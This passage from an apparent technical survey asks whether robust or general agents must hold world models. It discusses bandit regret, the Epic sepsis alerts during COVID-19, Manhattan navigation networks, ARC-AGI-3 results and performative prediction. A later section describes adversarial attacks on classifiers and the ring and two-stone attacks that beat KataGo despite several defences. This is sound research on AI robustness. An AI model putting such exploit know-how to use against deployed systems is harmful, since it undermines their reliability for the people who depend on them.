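The lower limit comes from changes that are too small to notice in time. Suppose the best option changes at random every n rounds and is better than the others by about 1/√n. An agent needs about n observations to detect a difference of that size, and by then the best option has changed again. It therefore loses about √n in each block of n rounds, or about T/√n over all T rounds. Shorter blocks would increase the total loss, but they also use up more of the variation that V allows. With a fixed number of options, the shortest blocks possible within V are about (T/V)^(2/3) rounds long, which gives the formula.

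Besbes and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It chooses options at random, favours those that have given higher rewards, and at regular intervals erases everything it has learned. Keeping old observations would make its estimates less noisy but more out of date. In a simulation with two options and V = 3, the algorithm's total regret grew as T^0.70, close to the predicted exponent of 2/3. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that using only recent observations, or giving older ones less weight, works equally well to within a constant factor.

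Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat each of 1,000 patients who test positive, and the test gets stuck once and is later repaired. Each event changes the success rate of both options by 0.49, so V is about 1. The formula gives an average regret on the order of 0.13 per patient. Over a million patients with the same total variation, it would be about 0.013. The doctor could do better, because learning whether one decision was right also reveals whether the other would have been. The bandit bound covers the harder case in which trying one option gives no information about the others.

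The algorithm's only inputs are the number of options, the number of rounds T and a limit V on the variation. It has no causal graph, no description of any shift and no information about why rewards change. Its average regret still approaches zero over time if V stays fixed, though this is no longer guaranteed if V grows in proportion to T. Low long-run regret under unannounced shifts therefore does not show that an agent had a world model beforehand. This does not contradict Richens and Everitt, who apply their claim about prior knowledge only to agents that adapt without retraining.

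Without a description of the shift, the agent also has to keep trying options that looked bad, in case they have improved. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the loss from this monitoring remains even when rewards contain little noise. A doctor who heard about the fault and the repair, and who knew how the test worked, could change policy immediately both times. Relearning also takes more feedback when the decision is more complex. With twenty binary observations there are about a million possible situations, and an agent that learned the best decision for each one separately would need new feedback on all of them after every change.

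Causal knowledge can make relearning faster, because a change such as a new disease rate alters fewer parts of a model with the right causal direction. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues studied a cause and an effect with k possible values each. They proved that, after a shift in the cause, the squared distance the parameters must move is at least k times as large for a model with the causal direction reversed. But after a shift in the effect, the reversed model sometimes adapted faster in their simulations, so fast adaptation is not a reliable sign that a model has the right causal direction.

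### Sepsis alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic

No pattern over time or list of known faults would have prepared a hospital program for COVID-19. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, studied the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many.

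Selection could explain part of the change, but not all of it. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The other alerts must have come from new patients or from changes in the condition of existing ones.

The first of the five questions about real shifts is already hard to answer in this case. The program's inputs were the same as before, but the environment contained a new cause of illness. As with the clinic's second test, one could add a variable for COVID-19 to the graph, set it to "absent" until 2020, and treat the outbreak as a mixture of local interventions on it. But no agent could have learned the variable's effects from earlier hospital records. Without the variable, separate local interventions on each vital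 sign could not reproduce the outbreak's effects, because it changed several vital signs together. The cancelled operations were a form of selection, so at least part of the shift replaced no mechanism in the graph, with or without the COVID-19 variable.

The program received no description of the outbreak. The rise in alerts was evidence that something had changed, but it could have meant more sepsis or more false alarms. The staff had information the program lacked, including news of the pandemic and their own examinations of patients. Staff at Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 hospitalisation.

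We also don't know whether the best policy changed, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the program's accuracy. The alerts may have correctly identified patients who were deteriorating. But they point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so it may not suit patients with COVID-19, and that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are scarce. If interruptions had become more disruptive, the utility function had changed along with the environment, and switching off an accurate program could have been the right decision.

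## New goals and new tasks

Richens and Everitt's theorem keeps the utility function fixed while the environment changes. But often the environment stays the same and someone gives the agent a new goal. *General agents contain world models*, by Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt, proves a separate theorem for this case. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals in one environment must have learned the environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action.

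### Goals made of several steps

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The simplest goals are to reach a given state, or take a given action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put several of these in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of precise actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

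The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance. If the best maintenance robot succeeds 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

### Recovering a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door. Each push opens it with probability 0.3, and the door then swings shut. We give the robot an either-or goal. It must press a red or a blue button and then push the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than k times. Because the robot presses the button first, its choice can depend only on information it already has.

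When k = 2, the chance of success is 38% with the red button and 62% with the blue one, so the robot should press blue. When k = 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it should press red. The best choice switches at the median number of openings, which is close to ten times the probability we want. We estimate the probability as (k − ½)/10, using the first k for which red is better, which gives 0.25. With a hundred pushes, the switch would come at k = 30 and the estimate would be 0.295.

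An imperfect robot can press the wrong button only when the two chances are close. At k = 2, a robot that pressed red would fall 38% short of the best achievable chance, so any robot with δ below 0.38 still has to press blue. A goal with N pushes has a depth of 2N + 1, because pressing the button is one sub-goal and each push adds two: returning to the door and getting the required result. If P is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that

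error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at n = 51 and 0.033 at n = 501. With δ = 0.9, the agent may achieve only a tenth of the best success rate, but the error is still at most 0.1 at n = 501. Long goals therefore require an agent to have an accurate model, even if it often fails at them.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the door opened only once in a hundred pushes, the error at n = 51 and δ = 0.1 could be 0.021, about twice the event's probability. An agent could ignore such an event and still meet the conditions.

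### Why immediate goals need no model

The bound is empty at n = 1 because it divides by n − 1. *General agents contain world models* shows that this reflects a real difference between short and long goals. Suppose an agent's goals concern only the very next step. If two buttons each open a door with probability p, pressing either one is optimal, whether p is 0.01 or 0.99. More generally, when every action has the same effects, any set of choices is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. The policy of an agent that is optimal for immediate goals therefore gives no bound on any single transition probability.

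Such an agent still needs to rank the actions for each possible target, but it doesn't need to know how likely any action is to succeed. If it presses the left button whenever we ask it to open the door, the left button must work at least as often as the right one. Longer goals require more knowledge of the environment because they let us compare an event with repeated occurrences of itself.

### Recovery from imperfect agents

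To test the method, the researchers used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They also used simpler either-or goals, such as opening the door r times in a row or failing to open it m times in a row. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.343, and four have 0.240. An optimal robot would therefore choose three failures over a single opening, and a single opening over four failures. These two choices alone show that the probability of the door opening is between 0.276 and 0.318.

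The researchers trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps in the environment. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Greatest depth setting in the test | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |

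Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked because the agents' failure rates were low on average. Nayebi's later theorem requires low regret only on average, so it covers this kind of agent.

Longer goals helped much less when the agent had little experience. The remaining error was probably in the agent's own model, since questioning a robot that is wrong about the door can only reveal its mistaken belief. Similarly, in the paper's theory, the same procedure recovers an agent's model, whether or not it is true, if we assume only that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model.

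Each agent in the experiment estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and then planned with them, although the recovery procedure had access only to its choices. The experiment therefore does not show that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers agents that never choose at random and always see the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. For a random policy, the procedure finds the value of k at which the agent becomes more likely to press red than blue. The error after N trials is at most

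√( 2P(1 − P)L/N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.189 at a depth of 51 and 0.046 at a depth of 501, compared with 0.105 and 0.033 for an agent that doesn't choose at random. The proof also requires δ to be below one half. A robot that chose its button by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would contain no information about the door.

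The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. For example, a robot in total darkness could wander at random until it had pushed the door ten times, without knowing when it had done so. It could still choose the right button at the start if it knew how often the door opened. Cifuentes notes that wandering is optimal only because the goals have no time limit, and that the result might fail if delay were penalized. The result does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes, because when all observations are identical, no goal about them requires knowledge of the transition probabilities.

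This makes the assumption of competence very demanding when states are hidden. The robot would have to choose well even when given goals in terms it could not check. The theorem establishes what such an agent must know, but gives little reason to think that training could produce one.

Cifuentes also proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The original goals allow many different orders of success and failure; "at most three openings in ten pushes", for example, includes 176 possible sequences. Cifuentes avoids this by comparing a run of openings with a run of failures, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n. But long runs are very unlikely. If the goal were either 8 openings in a row or 25 failures in a row, the best robot would succeed about once in 7,500 attempts. The failure rate is relative to the best achievable chance, so the theorem requires the robot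 to choose sensibly even between two outcomes that almost never happen. In the original either-or goals, by contrast, the better option always succeeds at least half the time.

### Adapting to goals and adapting to environments

*General agents contain world models* argues that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Its example is a state with two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y within the same time step. An agent that knows the joint probabilities of the next X and Y after each action can plan for any goal. These probabilities are almost always compatible with both X → Y and Y → X, so the agent does not need to know which variable affects the other.

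In the clinic example, if each time step brings a new patient, the four shares of patients are enough for a doctor to plan for any goal about future patients, such as finding two sick patients with negative results for a study. If the test gets stuck at positive, the doctor also needs to know the direction of the arrow, because the disease rate then depends on it.

The example shows that an agent can succeed with new goals without knowing the arrow. Success in new environments requires strictly more knowledge only if it also requires everything an agent must know to succeed with new goals. That condition holds only for variables that matter to the utility. For example, the 2024 theorem does not require the doctor to know about the unseen rash, but an agent that could pursue any goal, including goals about rashes, would have to know how common the rash is. So for the same set of variables,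 new environments require more knowledge, but an agent with many goals may need to know about more variables.

The difference also depends on how we divide time into steps. The researchers note that transition probabilities contain some causal information, since they describe the effects of actions. If the doctor's records listed the infection one step before the test result, the transition probabilities would show that the result depends on the earlier infection. The order of events would then give the direction of the arrow, unless the two had a hidden common cause. The two kinds of knowledge differ mainly for variables that affect each other faster than the agent observes them.

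### Directions through Manhattan

Finding routes through a city is a natural case for the theorem about goals, because the destinations vary while the streets stay the same. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some networks learned from the shortest routes between two points, and others from random walks. On new pairs of origins and destinations, the network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

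Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a valid route to the destination. The table shows the share of journeys that remained valid.

| Probability of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
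| Trained on random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

These detours override the agent's own decision but leave the streets and the destination unchanged. Richens and Everitt leave this type of change out of their theorem. For the network, this is a covariate shift, because the sequences of past turns it receives as input become unusual while the legal turns at each intersection and the best route onward stay the same. The experiment did not include closed roads, which would be a different kind of shift because they would change where a turn leads.

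An agent that met the conditions of the theorem about goals would have no trouble with these detours, because after each one the rest of the journey is a trip to the same destination from a different intersection. The network trained on shortest routes was therefore much less general than its near-perfect directions suggested, and the theorem does not imply that it had learned the map.

Vafa and colleagues also explain why a high share of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picked one of the seven columns at random, regardless of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They therefore tested whether a network allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection. The network trained on random walks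 scored 0.50 out of 1 on this measure, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. The street map they reconstructed from the directions of the network trained on random walks contained physically impossible streets.

They found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on synthetic games kept playing almost perfectly when the researchers forced some of its moves, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Championship games and shortest routes both leave out most of the situations that follow a bad move.

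### A good map and a lost position

A network that fails on detours may still have a map. The theorem implies that sufficient competence requires a model, but an agent can have a model and use it badly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found that the network trained on random walks did this. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. From the same activity, they could also correctly predict the next intersection after a legal turn in 89% of cases.

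The researchers then changed the network's internal activity so that it represented a different intersection, next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network made the right move from the new position more than half the time. The network therefore used the map to choose its moves. It also had a separate representation of the direction to the destination. When they removed it, the network's turns remained legal but it seldom reached distant destinations.

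*General agents contain world models* warns that this type of test can be circular. If we assume that an agent responds consistently to interventions on its internal model, we have already assumed much of what the 2024 theorem proves. The objection is weaker here because Beckmann and colleagues measured how often the network responded correctly.

They trace most of the network's illegal turns to losing track of its position. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the current intersection is weak, another intersection's pattern can be stronger. Many of these confusions are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. But the signal becomes especially weak after at least 60 turns if the destination is still at least 20 turns away. Such cases made up only 0.1% of the training data, but repeated detours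 make them much more common.

Strengthening the correct position signal after every turn raised the share of successful journeys with detours from 63% to 72%. The network therefore owes some of its failures to losing its position, but more than a quarter of the journeys still failed after this correction. A smaller network with a similarly accurate map succeeded in 77.5% of the journeys, which is further evidence that networks can differ in how well they use equally good maps.

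The networks trained on shortest routes had a different problem. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the current intersection for only 13% of intersections in one network and 17% in another, trained on slightly varied shortest routes. Both networks failed almost every journey with detours. The original conclusion that a network can give good directions despite having a poor map still stands for these two. Researchers are still looking for training methods that would help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), for example, uses the same Manhattan data to evaluate networks trained on shortest routes.

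### Tasks that bring a new environment

In ordinary language, a "new task" may involve more than a new goal. A delivery robot given a new address in a familiar city has only a new goal, but if it has to work in a hospital with lifts and locked doors, it meets new states, actions and rules. The theorem about goals assumes a fixed environment, so it does not cover the hospital, and success in the city cannot show that the robot knows how the lifts work.

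ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, tests this kind of change. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how its designers made each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo moves and sometimes click on a cell. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, without instructions. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

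The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number taken by people who are also playing for the first time. If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the system needs 100, the system gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Reasoning between actions does not affect the score. An earlier preview of the benchmark ranked systems by the number of levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a system could take up to 96,000 steps in each game, so exhaustive search was more practical than it is now. The current score favors systems that work out the rules from a few observations.

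People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but the best AI model scored only 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) gives 99.9% for the same model with OpenAI's own harness. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That result also used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude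 Fable 5.2.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | no harness | 0.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | standard setup | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | standard setup | 79% |

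Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning system in the foundation's separate competition scored 72.56%. Entrants can design a system specifically for these games, whereas the official ranking is meant to measure general-purpose models.

These scores are evidence that current systems can learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment quickly, not that they knew those rules beforehand. As with the clinic's second test, adding a variable for the current game would not change this, because the systems could not have learned the variable's effects in advance. The systems are more like the agents in the 2024 paper that receive new data after a shift.

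Some of the rise since March also comes from the change in setup. The first official runs used no harness, whereas the later standard harness lets a model keep notes as it plays. The effect of a harness can vary greatly between games. In tests that *ARC-AGI-3* describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1% with a researcher-designed one in a variant of one game, but scored zero both times in another game. When a harness stores notes about the rules, part of what the system has learned is outside the neural network. The theorems define an agent by its policy, and the notes help determine what the system does next, so what they contain is part of the agent's knowledge.

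## Adversarial inputs and environments that react to the agent

In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input to make a system give the wrong answer. Richens and Everitt give robustness to such attacks as an example of robustness to interventions. Whether an attack is one of the theorem's interventions depends on how we define the variables. The attacker also chooses the alteration after studying the system, which the theorem does not account for.

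### Attacks as interventions

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, and a program reports a stop sign if their brightness adds up to more than 10. Before any attack, every picture has a sum of 9 or 11, and the program is always right. An attacker can change the brightness of each pixel by 1. The attacker changes (6, 5), which is a stop sign, to (5, 4), and (6, 3), which is not, to (7, 4), so the program gets both wrong. This attack is a local intervention if the whole picture is one variable, because it is a fixed map from pictures to pictures. It is not local if each pixel is a variable, because whether a brightness of 6 becomes 5 or 7 depends on the other pixel.

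Some attacks are local under both descriptions. In 2017, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single faint patterns that make an image classifier misjudge most of the photographs they are added to. Adding the same pattern every time shifts each pixel by a fixed amount, regardless of the other pixels. Other attacks are local under neither description because they depend on a second variable. An attacker usually needs to know the right answer to push the system away from it, and the picture alone may not determine that answer.

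In the two-pixel example, a program with information about the attack could defeat it by reversing its answers. But an attacker who saw the reversed answers would leave the pictures unchanged, and the program would be wrong again. In the theorem, the agent picks a policy for a shift that is already fixed, whereas an attacker chooses the shift after seeing the policy.

The order of moves matters even for an agent with perfect causal knowledge. Suppose an attacker can either reverse all the clinic's test results or leave them as they are. A doctor who must commit to a policy first is in the same position as one who doesn't know whether the test is stuck. The doctor can guarantee at best 80% accuracy, by treating nobody, which means a regret of 0.10 whatever the attacker does. Unlike a broken test, which stays broken while the doctor works out what is wrong, an attacker can switch as soon as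 the doctor adapts.

An attack designed for one system and then used on another is an ordinary distribution shift for the second system, because the attack doesn't depend on that system's policy.

### Invariance to small changes

Most research on adversarial images considers changes too small to alter what a person sees. A robust classifier must then give the same answer for every picture within some distance of the original. As with noisy photographs, the best policy doesn't change, so there is no switching point to calculate from.

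This kind of robustness is also easy to achieve without any knowledge, since a program that always answers "stop sign" is perfectly invariant. Invariance is informative only in combination with accuracy. Together, they show that the classifier has learned which pictures go with which labels and has left some space between the classes, which is associative knowledge.

The researchers supply the causal assumption, so the classifier doesn't have to represent it. They assume that changing a few pixels doesn't change the road sign, because the sign causes the picture. If the input were a drug dose and the label were the patient's recovery, changing the input could change the correct label, and invariance would be a mistake.

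### What a denoiser must know

Robustness to random noise can require much more knowledge of the inputs if the task is to recover the original input. Suppose a sensor sends +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, 20% of patients are sick, and transmission adds normally distributed noise with variance 1. A received value of 0 is equally likely for both kinds of patient, so the best estimate is the average signal before any evidence, 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. We can work out the disease rate from this one output of an ideal denoiser.

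The general result is Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins published in 1956 and credited to Maurice Tweedie. Let x be the original input and y the same input after adding normal noise with variance s². Then

E[x|y] = y + s² ∇log p(y)

Here p(y) is the density of the noisy inputs and ∇log p(y) is the gradient of its logarithm, which points toward more common values. To prove the formula, write p(y) as the average, over all originals x, of a normal density centred on x. The gradient of each of these normal densities at y is the density itself times (x − y)/s². Averaging over x gives

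∇p(y) = p(y) × (E[x|y] − y) / s²

and dividing by p(y) gives the formula. For the sensor at y = 0, the gradient of log p is −0.6, which agrees with the estimate above.

A denoiser with the smallest possible squared error outputs E[x|y], so subtracting y from its output and dividing by s² gives the gradient of log p(y) everywhere. Integrating the gradient gives log p(y) up to a constant, which we find by making the total probability 1. Since we know exactly how the noise blurs the distribution of x, we can then undo the blur to recover that distribution. Diffusion models rely on the same connection to generate images by applying a trained denoiser repeatedly.

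An imperfect denoiser contains an approximate version of the gradient. If its regret (excess squared error) is δ, the average squared error in the gradient is δ/s⁴. For example, this error is 0.016 when s = 0.5 and δ = 0.001. As in Theorem 2, low regret implies approximate knowledge, but this result needs only one kind of shift.

But if we add noise to records of both the disease and the test result, an ideal denoiser will contain the four shares of patients and nothing about the direction of the causal arrow between disease and test result. Although adding noise is a mixture of translations, it doesn't reveal the direction, because the noise enters the record after the disease and the test have already affected each other. Richens and Everitt compare their result with the causal hierarchy theorem, according to which complete knowledge of what one would observe without intervening is almost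 always insufficient to predict the effects of every intervention. A denoiser supplies this observational knowledge, whereas optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions are enough to predict the effects of interventions.

### Classifiers with meaningful gradients

A classifier has an easier job than a denoiser, since it only has to name what is in the picture. We can still apply Tweedie's formula to each class separately and subtract. For an ideal classifier of noisy pictures of cats and dogs, this gives

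∇log( P(dog|y) / P(cat|y) ) = ( E[x|y, dog] − E[x|y, cat] ) / s²

The left side is the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would move the classifier toward "dog". The right side is the difference between two reconstructions of the picture, one assuming it shows a dog and the other assuming it shows a cat. So the gradient should highlight features a person would also use, such as ears and muzzles.

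Experiments have found this pattern. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers look like noise, while those of classifiers trained on adversarial examples follow edges and other visible features. Simran Kaur, Jeremy Cohen and Zachary Lipton found the same year that gradients also follow visible features in classifiers made robust by averaging over random noise, which is the case closest to the formula. The formula assumes an ideal classifier and normal noise, so it only suggests an explanation for the results of adversarial training.

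These gradients are evidence that a robust classifier has learned something about what its inputs look like, but not that it distinguishes causes from mere correlates. If every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow, the best reconstruction of a wolf includes snow, and the gradient will include it too.

### Superhuman Go programs

In board games, an opponent can attack with legal moves instead of tiny alterations. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network about any position, but had no access to the network's weights. It won more than 97% of its games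 against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness, which involves groups of stones that form a closed ring. KataGo evaluates such a ring as safe when it is in danger, and corrects the evaluation too late to save it. The same attack beat other Go programs without further training, and human experts have learned to carry it out unaided.

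In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the programs are far stronger than people, each move offers the attacker few options, and playing safely against attacks doesn't conflict with playing well. Beginners can also easily learn to avoid this particular attack.

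KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence, which starts a small share of the practice games from positions that contain rings. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its output from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, in case the local processing caused the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's search, and 64 visits per move are enough for the December 2023 version to play at a superhuman level. The result for that version at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

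| Version attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Extra practice positions, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Extra practice positions, December 2023 | new ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra practice positions, December 2023 | new ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Extra practice positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
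| Nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on. After nine rounds, for example, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to earlier attackers. But new attackers found variants that look almost the same to a person, such as a ring of a different size or with different stones inside. One of them won 81% of its games using less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program.

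This fits the difference between a fixed shift and one that depends on the policy. A fixed attack is part of the environment, and a program can learn the right response from examples. Tseng and colleagues found that this took few resources. An attacker that trains against the finished program searches for whatever the examples left out, so its attack depends on the policy the program learned.

KataGo lost even though it has the exact rules of Go and can calculate what the board will look like after any sequence of moves. In principle, one could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone. If a win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0, KataGo's regret against the original attacker was close to 0.97, because even an amateur can beat that opponent. Theorem 3 guarantees that one can compute good policies from an accurate model, but the computation may take too long to finish,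 and a program that relies on a learned shortcut can fail wherever the shortcut is wrong.

The "gift" attack is an especially clear example. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The network was trained under that rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule makes illegal.

More search sometimes compensated for the bad judgement, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows, but the attack with the larger ring still won more than half its games against a very long search. The transformer also lost games, so the convolutional network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that share its misjudgements. Its games would then rarely reach the positions that expose the mistake, just as the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan rarely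 include a wrong turn.

More recent evidence is less systematic. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. He won the deciding game with sound conventional play, avoiding fights and securing territory, so his victory is little evidence about the ring weakness. In August the champion Ke Jie, who lost 0–3 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said that people can now beat the best programs by "playing stupid". According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he described chaotic moves that the program follows passively until it collapses, and said that this can work even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage. He gave no win rates, but his remark suggests that the problem has outlasted the 2024 defences.

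### Forecasts that change their outcomes

An environment can react to a system even when no one intends harm. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced the term "performative prediction" for cases in which deploying a model changes the data it is then used on. They write D(θ) for the data distribution after model θ is deployed. The "performative risk" of θ is its expected loss on data from D(θ), so changing the model changes both the predictions and the outcomes.

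For example, suppose a hospital program forecasts the risk that a certain type of patient will deteriorate. With no forecast the risk is 60%. The higher the forecast, the more attention staff give these patients, so that

actual risk = 0.6 − 0.5 × forecast

The first version of the program learns from old records and forecasts 60%. The staff respond and the risk falls to 30%, so the forecast looks badly wrong. If the hospital retrains the program after each period, the forecasts develop as follows:

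| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 60% | 30% | 45% | 37.5% | 41.3% |
| Actual risk | 30% | 45% | 37.5% | 41.3% | 39.4% |

The forecasts approach 40%, the only forecast that is true once people have heard it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast "performatively stable". If each additional percentage point in the forecast lowered the risk by more than one point, every correction would overshoot and retraining would never settle. They prove more generally that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

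A stable forecast need not have the lowest performative risk. If the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the patient deteriorates, 0 if not), the expected loss is 0.2400 for a forecast of 40% and 0.2388 for 42.5%. The 42.5% forecast is false, since the actual risk would then be 38.75%, but its loss is lower because it makes the outcome slightly easier to predict. Neither forecast is best for the patients, whose risk would fall to 10% if the program always forecast 100%.

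In a causal graph where the forecast affects the staff's attention, which in turn affects the patient, the five versions have the same mechanisms and differ only in the program's policy, so this is not one of the theorem's shifts. The forecast also affects the outcome, which the original theorem rules out.

Retraining reached the stable forecast without information about how forecasts affect patients, just as a bandit algorithm can adapt without information about why rewards change. Choosing 40% from the start would have required knowledge of how forecasts affect patients. Records from before deployment contain no information about this effect, but in this example two different forecasts and their results are enough to calculate the line.

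### People who respond to a rule

People can also respond to the rule behind a system's decisions. In the earlier example, students' exam scores were 2 points higher for each extra hour of study, but the hour itself caused only 1 of those points and hidden motivation accounted for the other. If a college admits students by predicted score, they may all study an extra hour. This change is a translation, so it belongs to the theorem's class of shifts, although its size depends on the college's policy. The old formula predicts that scores will rise by 2 points, but they rise by only 1.

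To correct the formula in advance, the college must know how much effect an hour of study has. The correction would be 2 points if studying had no effect, and zero if motivation had no direct effect. The old records are the same in all three cases. Anticipating the reaction therefore requires causal knowledge here, although accurate prediction before the reaction did not.

John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved a related result in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020). They showed that designing a rule that encourages people to improve the outcome itself, rather than only their measurements, involves solving a causal inference problem.

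### Extending the theorem to decisions with effects

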